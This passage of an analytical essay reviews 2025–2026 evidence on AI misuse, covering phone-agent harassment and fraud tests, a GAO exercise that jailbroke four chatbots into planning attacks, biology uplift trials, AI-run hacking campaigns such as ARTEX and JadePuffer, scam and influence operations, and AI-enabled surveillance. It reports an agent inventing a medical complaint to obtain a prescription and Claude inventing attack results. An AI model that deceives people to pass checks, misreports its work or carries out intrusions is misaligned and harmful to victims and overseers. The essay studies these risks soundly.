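The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, based its tasks on real violations of six Chinese laws and regulations. It defined 144 basic tasks and tested five agents on 50 of them, using a real phone. A person had to approve every action, and blocked the last one if it would have done harm, such as tapping to send an abusive message. For comparison, the researchers also did the 50 tasks by hand, averaging 78 seconds per task.

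| Agent's model | Tasks completed | Tasks refused | Average time per task | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 96% | 0% | 89 seconds | Negligible, run locally |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 14% | 320 seconds | 21.5 cents |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 78% | 20% | 272 seconds | 3.8 cents |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 78% | 0% | 58 seconds | Negligible, run locally |
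| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% | 204 seconds | 12.1 cents |

GPT-5.4 scored low mostly because it refused tasks. The researchers used plain requests and did not try to get around the guardrails, but the other four models still refused at most a fifth of the tasks, and the two open-weight ones refused none.

GUI-Owl's result is more worrying because the model is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, where no developer can see what it is doing. Even a model that small is apparently good enough to send messages and post comments.

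Sun and colleagues conclude that small open-weight agents may already meet the practical conditions for automated misuse at scale. GUI-Owl fails about one task in five, so it needs about 75 seconds for each success, which is slower than the speed figures suggest and close to the human average. Its advantage over people is that it can run all day without pay. At that pace, one phone could complete over 1,100 tasks in 24 hours.

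It is less clear whether commercial models would be cheaper than human workers. A person working at the researchers' pace would complete about 46 tasks an hour. The computing for 46 successes would cost about $11.50 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about $2.20 with Seed-2.0-Pro. Sun and colleagues write that commercial models offer no cost advantage for large-scale use, but these figures support that claim better for Gemini than for Seed. Neither model would save much money for a syndicate that uses captive workers.

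The study did not test scale. An agent passed a bulk task, such as posting the same comment under many posts, if it completed two repetitions. Because the researchers blocked the final actions, the apps' owners had little reason to react. A real campaign would need many accounts and would lose some to bans, so the supply of accounts might limit its size once the labour was free.

The tasks also vary widely in seriousness. Harassment made up 38% of the 144 tasks and fraud about 12%, but another 12% involved things like flaunting wealth or arguing against marriage, which Chinese rules restrict but few people elsewhere would call harmful. In a larger test that compared each action with a recorded example, most agents did best on the fraud tasks, because sending a fraudulent message takes the same taps as sending an honest one. These results don't show that victims would have believed the messages.

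That similarity also makes fraud hard for guardrails to catch. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment requests at the first step but only 1.4% of fraud requests. Yet the models often recognised harm when the researchers asked them to judge a request instead of carrying it out. GUI-Owl identified 69% of the harmful tasks this way but refused none of them as an agent. A company that runs a model for its customers could therefore screen each request separately before the agent starts, though someone running the model at home could leave this screening out.

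In a separate case study, Claude Opus 4.8 needed a prescription to buy a restricted product. It invented a medical complaint without being told to, obtained the prescription from an online doctor and paid. One case can't establish how often this would work, but it shows that an agent may lie to get past a check that depends on a person believing what they are told.

### Attack plans from four chatbots

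A chatbot can at most help plan a bombing or an attack on a power grid, because the attack itself has to happen in the physical world. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, tested this kind of help in spring 2026 and published the results on 18 November. Its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the four chatbots to planning a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to planning an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage.

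GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four chatbots refused some requests or reacted in other ways, but investigators got past their guardrails with common techniques. Each chatbot produced a plan, including a target and a method, in less than 12 hours. The auditors did not disclose the prompts or which chatbot had produced which plan.

The auditors checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive devices would work, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. But one plan gave the wrong date for the event it was meant to coincide with, and others had inaccurate maps or overlooked walls. A careless attacker might have failed because of these mistakes, but a careful one would have found them on a visit, as the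 auditors did.

"Viable" here describes the information, not the chance that an attack would succeed. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. An untrained person might have needed longer or missed an error that a professional investigator would correct automatically. The investigators tested each platform only once, so the results cannot show which is safest.

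Anthropic objected that GAO's auditors had not measured uplift because they had no comparison with what a person could find without AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO agreed that a controlled comparison with web searches would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports.

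The objection is strong because the auditors did make a claim about speed. They wrote that the details were not novel and that many were on the internet, but that AI had produced in hours plans that "could have taken weeks or months", as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Nobody timed a second team that had only a search engine, though such a comparison is feasible. In 2024 Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had some teams plan a biological attack with the internet alone and others with an AI model as well. They found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Those models are now very old, so the result is weak evidence about 2026, but a test with the same design would have answered Anthropic.

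OpenAI instead reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. It judged that only three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and said the newer model refused the requests behind those three. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work at GAO, told FedScoop that one company had described about a third of the exchanges as harmless, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something safer. He said the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

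Walsh's point holds up well. Three failures in 325 is less than 1%, but a person who makes 325 independent requests, each with a 1% chance of getting past the guardrails, has a 96% chance of at least one success. The average refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of protection against someone who keeps trying. The replay also used a fixed set of old requests, whereas an investigator whom the new model refused would have tried another approach. OpenAI's result is evidence that its guardrails improved, but measuring by how much would require a new test.

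### Novices in the laboratory

None of these tests measured whether advice can replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked when it tried to grow bacteria. Testing this requires putting untrained people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports one of the largest trials of this kind. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the laboratory work of producing a virus.

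Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the whole workflow. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced the novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

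Small gains multiply when every step in a process has to work. An uplift of 1.4 times at each of five steps would raise the chance of finishing more than fivefold. The completion rates show no such gain, but only nine of the 153 participants finished, so the trial had little chance of detecting one. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks, but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

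Novices gain far more from AI on computer-based tasks than on laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices were using them, so involving a novice often made the results worse. In the laboratory, by contrast, the AI needed a person to do the physical work.

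The two studies give some support to the view that tacit knowledge is a real barrier, and some evidence against Brent and McKelvey's view that safety assessments rely on it too heavily. But both studies tested beginners, and a trained scientist who lacks one speciality, as Aum's virologist did, already has practical laboratory skills and might gain more from the advice. The laboratory trial also used models that are now well over a year old, and later ones may be better at working out why an experiment has failed. Because such trials take months to run and longer to publish, their results will always be about older models than the ones people can use.

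### From planning to doing, and from a test to a defended target

| Test | The AI's part | Comparison | Result | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Zero Energy | The break-in, from a starting point partly inside | An older model | 23 of 23 completed runs; none for the older model | Automatic protection, with nobody responding |
| Sun and colleagues | The whole task, up to a blocked final action | Researchers working by hand | 6% to 96% of tasks, depending on the model | Mainly the models' own guardrails |
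| GAO | Planning | None | Usable plans from four of four chatbots | The guardrails of public chatbots |
| Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues | Advice | Novices with only the internet | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | None, apart from the difficulty of the work |

The AI completed tasks when every step was digital and it could quickly see whether a step had succeeded. It planned or advised on physical work. The phone study suggests that AI is becoming less limited in obtaining goods, because an agent can order and pay for them. Walsh had described this limit to Cybernews, saying that a chatbot cannot go to the shop for you. Somebody still has to receive the delivery and do the physical work, and the laboratory trial suggests that many people would fail at this stage.

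It is harder to judge how far the results apply to defended targets, because almost no one in these tests was trying to stop the attacker. The GAO test was the most realistic in one respect, since the companies did not know about it and the investigators therefore faced the same guardrails as any other user. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

The most useful evidence on hacking comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It was barely better at avoiding detection, scoring 52% compared with 51%.

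Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the same model beat Zero Energy, which AISI describes as hardened. The two findings may be compatible, because AISI's models started partly inside the network, some protection was off, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to treat either result as conclusive about well-protected networks.

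Speed can partly make up for poor hiding. As an invented example, suppose a company's security team has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder each hour. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would finish unnoticed about 1% of the time. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would finish unnoticed 20% of the time, and one that matched that model's fastest run would do so 57% of the time. At the 20% rate, an attacker who did not care which company they broke into could expect one success for every five companies tried, at a computing cost of about $840. If the team had a 50% chance of stopping the intruder each hour, even the fastest attack would succeed less than 3% of the time. An agent that had to hide would probably also work more slowly than one that did not.

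Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The NCSC still advised British organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to take old systems offline. Real networks can be harder to attack than the range, because most companies use cloud services with security tools it lacked, or easier, because many have forgotten machines and careless staff, which it also lacked.

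AISI plans to correct the starting position in its next version of Zero Energy and to test models from both outside and inside the network, which will show whether they can break in. Measuring how well they do against an alert defender would also require a security team that is allowed to disconnect machines during the attack.

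## Recorded use of AI by criminals and state-backed hackers

Criminals and government hackers already use AI against real victims, though AISI has yet to test an AI agent against a security team that can fight back. Most of what the public knows about these uses comes from companies that sell AI or security software, and the rest from police, journalists and a few academics. In the recorded cases, the AI's role ranged from polishing a fraudster's messages to carrying out most of an extortion.

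### Romance fraud

Workers in the romance-baiting compounds of Southeast Asia were still using AI mainly as an assistant when Gressel and colleagues finished their interviews in 2025. Besides ChatGPT, most of the 34 insiders they asked about AI described face-swapping software for short video calls. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. The researchers found their interviewees through charities and survivor networks, and most had been low-level workers, so the syndicates may have tried more than these people knew about.

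In the researchers' week-long trial, volunteers complied more often with an AI agent than with a human partner. Most volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent and rated it as more trustworthy. A few wondered whether it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but it may also mean that people notice the signs and don't act on them until somebody raises the possibility. If so, a well-timed warning could protect some victims.

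The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and ten of the 32 who started dropped out. The trial therefore could not show whether an agent can keep strangers talking when they are free to stop replying, which is how real fraudsters lose most of their targets.

AI companies would struggle to spot romance-baiting from the conversations alone. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' moderation tools on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and none of the tools correctly identified any of them. One of the tools caught 97.6% of conversations about fake tax demands. A tax fraudster threatens people and asks for money, but a romance-baiting worker is friendly for weeks and then hands the victim to a specialist, who may not use the model.

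The insiders' claim that trafficked workers were cheaper than a model predates the 2026 price cuts. In a hypothetical example, if a worker sends 800 messages a day and a model can write each one for a cent, the model would cost $8 a day, which may be more than a syndicate spends on feeding and guarding a captive. After an 80% cut like OpenAI's in July, it would cost $1.60. Models are probably now cheaper for routine chat, or soon will be, but this is inferred from prices rather than from syndicates' own accounts.

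Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes gangs that avoid paying for AI by stealing customers' access keys, the passwords that software uses to run a model, so that the customers are billed instead. A scam syndicate that did this would have even less reason to hold people captive to chat with its targets, but it would still need specialists to take the targets' money.

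### Influence campaigns

AI has done a larger share of the work in some political influence campaigns, because most of that work was writing. Anthropic describes nine such operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It traced one to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that seems to have changed its politics to suit its clients. The agency used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake local news sites. Seventy matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters then promoted the sites.

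The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. At an hour per article, one person would need about five years of full-time work to write them. The Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people for this kind of job. But Anthropic found little sign that real people read or shared most of the articles, and it rated the campaign two on a six-point scale of reach.

A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached four on the same scale through radio. Its organiser used Claude to turn talking points into scripts for a station in the capital, Bangui, which the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had set up in 2017. The station broadcast the material every day, and local news outlets repeated it. The organiser also used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, and to score the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss.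 Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the organiser attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

In both campaigns AI replaced writers and office staff, but the campaigns either found an audience by other means or found none. This fits the studies of the Internet Research Agency's tweets, which suggested that public attention limited that campaign more than the supply of posts did. However, the evidence is biased, because Anthropic can see a campaign while its organisers are still writing the material, and it bans them when it finds them. Some of these campaigns may have had few readers only because Anthropic stopped them early.

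### Hackers who mostly used AI to prepare

Hackers typically misuse AI in less dramatic ways than the famous cases suggest. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to build tools before an attack. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network after breaking in, which is what AISI's cyber ranges mostly test.

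The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second half. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned.

Even modest help from AI can be enough to breach badly protected targets. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking criminal with little skill used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in under six weeks. The owners had left the controls open to the internet behind weak passwords, and Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a software flaw. AI made it practical for an unskilled person to break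 into hundreds of devices, although a skilled person could have broken into any one of them without it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Two months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed what it called a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

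Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it, or choosing which stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. An operator who spent ten minutes on every hour of Claude's work could supervise six intrusions at once.

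The human labour saved in this operation may differ from the five- to tenfold reduction that the bottleneck formula gives for automating 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic based the 80% to 90% estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and software makes far more requests than a person would to do the same job. The estimate also covers only tactical work, so it leaves out choosing the targets and building the software that coordinated Claude. The true saving could be smaller for these reasons, or larger if the operators' few minutes of approval were the only human work left.

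Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Carlini and colleagues had predicted that thieves could tolerate such errors, and this group evidently did, but Anthropic still considered the errors an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

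Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. By then the group seems to have passed some of its access to other teams, who could have carried on without Claude. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic said. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because only Anthropic has the full record of what Claude did and only the victims know what they lost.

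### ARTEX

The group behind the 2025 campaign had to build its own software to coordinate the AI. By the summer of 2026, anyone could download a similar program called ARTEX for free. It connects an AI model to hacking tools and divides the work of a break-in among several agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), a developer known as Autumn-27 published it in July for authorised security testing.

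On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It said ARTEX let people "with minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The table covers four of the campaigns, with figures from that article, The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) and iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

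| Attackers | Targets | Reported results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, over 11 days | Nine intrusions confirmed in writing; about 140 claimed in an interview | The Vanguard USA |
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with China | More than 2,250 customers of an online backup service | At least 162 customers' systems compromised | iAfrica |
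| Probably one person in China, working for profit | South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen | The Vanguard USA |
| A South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen; seven suspects arrested | iAfrica |

The numbers of targets are much more reliable than the numbers of victims. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* (2026) explains that Storm-0940 tried to enter the systems of 2,250 customers in the attack on the backup service. Some outlets reported that it had gained access to all of them. The 162 victims that the security company Huntress identified are about 7% of that number.

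The two figures for Vapor Panda differ even more. CrowdStrike, the security company that tracked the group, confirmed in its report that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but this included cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The group succeeded against about 4% of its targets by the first figure and about 70% by the second.

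People were still directing the work. Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered show a Vapor Panda operator giving the agents instructions in Chinese at decision points, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The same article describes an unrelated campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America that used a different AI tool. The attackers broke in by hand, then an agent took over and gained control of the network in three to four days. This resembles AISI's Zero Energy range, where the models also started partway inside. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

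The operators gained speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically gives up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could give more than 1,500. The number of commands is a poor measure of progress, since an agent may try many useless ones. The computing was probably affordable. The planning agents in one Vapor Panda intrusion processed about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. That would cost $140 at an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, close to the $168 of a median run on Zero Energy, or $1,400 at a dollar per million. The group may have paid less by running the models on its own machines, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

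The attacker who robbed the South Korean banks used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break in, then asked Claude to help find groups on the messaging service Telegram that might buy the stolen data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). One person could now break into several banks within weeks but still had to find a buyer, much as Herley's password thieves needed money mules.

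ARTEX may also have helped attackers reach some well-protected organisations. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that unidentified attackers, apparently using ARTEX, stole data from three American intelligence agencies, including the CIA, and that the European Commission shut down two staff apps after an ARTEX attack. Neither case shows how much of the work ARTEX did or whether the attackers got beyond the edges of these organisations' networks.

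### JadePuffer and the Thai finance ministry

The recorded case with the least visible human involvement is an extortion from the summer of 2026 by an attacker that Sysdig, a cloud security company, named JadePuffer. On 1 July, Clark (2026) described the attack in *JADEPUFFER* as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model had run from start to finish. The attacker entered one server, searched it for passwords and other secrets, and used that server to attack a second one that held a company's production database.

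There is good evidence that a model was writing and sending the commands. The commands came with a running commentary in plain language on why each step was worth taking, which people seldom write in code they will use once. When a login attempt failed, the attacker found the cause and sent a working correction in 31 seconds. The attacker also reacted to text on the first server that only a reader would have understood. Clark says someone had planted this text, so the first server was probably a decoy and the database's owner the only known victim.

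The evidence that no person was involved is weaker. The attacker entered the database with an administrator's password, and Sysdig never found out where the password came from. A person may have supplied it and chosen the target too. Sysdig also could not see what instructions the model had received. Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, argues in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that a person was still directing it and appeared to be unskilled.

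The attack did a lot of damage but was a poor way to make money. It encrypted 1,342 settings records, deleted the originals, and then deleted whole databases. But it did not store the encryption key or send it to anyone, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The ransom note gave a bitcoin address that appears in programming manuals as an example but also belongs to a working account, so Clark could not tell whether the model had copied it from its training data or the operator had chosen it. If an extortionist kept failing to save the keys, few victims would probably pay, as WannaCry's makers found.

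In July, after the operation had become public, the attacker returned to the first server with new ransomware designed to destroy AI model files, as Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports.

A second attack from this period may have been just as automated. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) mentions that somebody used an open-source tool to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. The mention is one clause in a survey of misuse, and it leaves out what part people played, what the attackers took and how the attack ended. Without those details, the case is weak evidence for anything except that a government ministry was among the targets.

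### Who saw what, and who gains from telling it

Each AI company can see only what its own users do. Anthropic acknowledged this limit for the 2025 campaign, in which the group could also have been using other companies' models. No company can see what attackers do with an open-weight model on their own machines, and many attackers seem to be moving to such models. In the ARTEX systems that investigators examined, the most common models were from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI attributed this to the models' low cost, ability and "lack of observable guardrails".

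Much of what investigators know about these attackers comes from their carelessness. CrowdStrike learned how the thief in the South Korean case worked because the thief had left files, including records of conversations with an AI, on servers that anyone could open. Amazon caught other ARTEX agents because they sent their working notes to decoy machines (Moses, 2026). Attackers who protect their servers and recognise decoys are probably missing from the record, and they are likely to be more capable.

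The attackers' records also contain a new kind of error. Investigators can usually assume that human hackers believed what they wrote in their notes, but Claude's notes from the 2025 campaign included invented successes. According to JadePuffer's code, the victim's data had been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. Amazon could not verify what the ARTEX agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Victim counts based on such records are probably too high.

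Many victims, however, keep quiet, which lowers the count of recorded cases. Someone who lost their savings to a romance scam may be ashamed, and a company may fear for its reputation or want to pay a ransom privately.

Most of the sources also have a commercial interest in what they report. Sysdig and CrowdStrike sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Anthropic ended its account of the 2025 campaign by recommending AI for defence. That is a reason to be careful with words like "first" and "unprecedented", but it does not mean the incidents were invented. Anthropic's disclosures are also embarrassing for the company, because they show criminals getting past its guardrails. The FBI sells nothing, but its alert is only partly independent because it draws on security companies' findings. For example, its count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet came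 from the security company Censys, and does not show how many belonged to criminals.

Of the ARTEX cases, the South Korean bank thefts have the strongest evidence. CrowdStrike traced the attacker, two of the banks reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people, and the country's financial regulator warned their customers. By contrast, almost all the evidence for JadePuffer comes from one company's records of one attack.

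### Old attacks at a new price

Happe and colleagues reviewed the published misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that attackers use AI to speed up their work but rarely for new kinds of attack. The 2026 cases mostly support this conclusion. Investigators recognised nearly all the methods, and Meyers told Korean reporters that AI mainly makes existing attacks faster and larger. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, but even it says that none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique.

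In the cost-per-target model, a lower price is enough to create new victims, even without new methods. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used AI agents against 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions and built a website for looking up a movement's supporters by name. The methods may have been familiar, but a campaign of this size would previously have taken a team.

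Vapor Panda's attacks allow a rough comparison of the same group with and without AI. CrowdStrike has followed the group since 2021 and had never seen it use AI for break-ins before October 2026. In the October campaign, it attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days and moved into industries it had not been known to target, such as pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy. This suggests that AI greatly helps even a skilled state-backed group, contrary to what Carlini and colleagues expected in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because CrowdStrike had found the server that controlled the attacks, so it may have seen more of this campaign than of earlier ones.

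There are also early signs that AI is finding new weaknesses. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, which included at least two undergraduates, that used AI agents to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in its own laboratory and separately tried to break into government networks through the same kinds of product. If such searches become common, attackers will soon do more than repeat known attacks.

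It is much less clear that total harm has risen. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, but it had just learned what ARTEX looked like, so better detection may explain part of the increase. None of these counts includes losses. Anthropic says that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it investigated. There is good evidence that attacks became cheaper and more numerous in 2026, but only weak evidence of how much worse off victims are overall.

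### What bans and patching achieved

Banning an account stops the work that depends on it. Bans seem to have worked best against influence campaigns, which need months to build an audience. They have been less effective against hackers, who can change models within a day. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, so a ban would have affected the keys' real owners first. Amazon found one ARTEX operation that used stolen keys to pay for the search for more keys.

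Withdrawing the software was even less effective. ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies were already circulating, and Vapor Panda began its campaign nine days later.

Strict guardrails may have worked better, at least on the strongest models. Anthropic found no hacking operation that used its Fable or Mythos models, which have extra protection against such use, although criminals had tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. But the attackers may also not have needed the best models. The ARTEX campaigns, for example, ran mostly on one of DeepSeek's cheaper models.

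Basic maintenance would have prevented many of the recorded break-ins. JadePuffer relied on weaknesses that had been public for years. The 600 firewalls needed better passwords, not a software update. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the operator gave the agents a Greek government body's access keys from a 2022 file, and the body had apparently never changed them. But AI agents are especially good at finding systems that go unpatched because everyone has forgotten them, such as old supplier portals.

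Detection still works to some extent. The FBI noted that ARTEX generates a lot of conspicuous network activity and may set off alarms, but that its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. A three-hour attack that began at midnight would be over before staff who arrived at nine saw the alarm. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated also used agents to automatically alter its malware whenever a security product recognised it.

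The clearest success came when police in South Korea arrested seven suspects over the attacks on more than 90 organisations. A gang cannot replace the members who choose its targets and sell what it steals as easily as a banned user can open another account or switch to another model.

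## Governments that automate surveillance, repression and targeting

Police can break up a criminal gang by arresting its members, but when a government harms its own people, the police often carry out the harm. Governments also have money, equipment and large staffs, so cheap machine labour should help them less than it helps a gang that could never afford specialists. But automation could still let governments do tasks that are too large for any human staff, such as reading everyone's messages. It could also reduce the number of people who have to agree before a government can do harm.

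### What the Stasi could not read

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, probably came as close as any organisation to watching a whole population by hand. In October 1989 it had about 91,000 staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, according to *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel, 2015). The Soviet KGB had one staff member per nearly 600 inhabitants. The Stasi also had about 189,000 informants, or one for every 90 or so citizens, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. Staff and informants together came to about one for every 59 inhabitants.

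All letters went through hidden checkpoints in East Germany's 15 sorting offices, where Stasi officers in postal uniforms picked out suspicious ones by their address, handwriting or appearance. Other officers steamed these open and copied them, usually with twelve hours to get them back into the post. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi files, 2,192 officers worked on postal control.

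According to an internal Stasi thesis, one reader got through about 800 letters a day. Arno Polzin, in his chapter on postal control in the book Münkel edited, doubts that anyone could have kept this up, since the handwriting varied and the list of things to look for kept growing. Even if all 2,192 officers had only read letters, at that speed they would have read one a day for every nine inhabitants. At a more believable 80 letters a day each, they would have read one for every 94 inhabitants.

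Telephone calls were even harder to monitor. By the late 1980s the Stasi had the equipment to listen to at most 4,000 domestic calls at once, but it had far too few staff to maintain the equipment and analyse what people said.

Labour was a bottleneck even for the Stasi, probably the largest secret police force in the world relative to population. It had about 16,000 staff in 1956 and kept hiring until East Germany's financial crisis almost stopped its growth after 1983. Informants filled some of the gaps, but staff still had to read their reports.

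### The price of reading everyone

An AI model would remove most of the bottleneck created by relying on people to read messages. Suppose a person sends and receives 100 messages a day, averaging 30 words each. Those 3,000 words come to about 4,000 tokens, and instructions to the model and a short report on the person might add another 1,000. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, reading that person's messages would cost half a cent a day. A human reading 250 words a minute would need 12 minutes, which would cost $3 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour.

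The table applies these figures to a country of 16.4 million people, about the size of East Germany in 1989.

| | AI model | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| One person for one day | $0.005 | $3 |
| Everyone for one day | $82,000 | $49 million |
| Everyone for one year | $30 million | $18 billion |
| Readers on duty each day | 0 | 410,000 |

The human readers alone would outnumber the Stasi's entire staff by more than four to one. Many governments could afford the model even if it reread the past month's messages every day to follow long conversations, which would raise the yearly bill to about $700 million.

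The estimate leaves out the cost of getting the messages and acting on the results. Many apps now encrypt messages so that even the company carrying them cannot read them, and a government would have to break into phones or force companies to weaken the protection. If the model flagged 1% of the population each day and an officer spent an hour on each case, the government would need 20,500 officers on duty just to investigate the cases. Automation would move the bottleneck from reading to investigating and arresting, though a government willing to arrest the wrong people could skip much of the investigating.

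### When people refuse

A government that can read everything still needs people who will act on what it learns. Knowing what people thought did not save the East German government. In the autumn of 1989 the Stasi's staff had plenty of weapons, but they did not fight the opening of the Berlin Wall, the crowds that occupied their offices or the dissolution of their ministry.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove a leader's dependence on other people's cooperation. They note that nobody seizes power alone. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the networks working. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn others, and a leader who expects this may never give the order. If AI becomes able to do most of their work, including fighting with drones and robots,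 a leader whom the AI obeys no longer needs their consent. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

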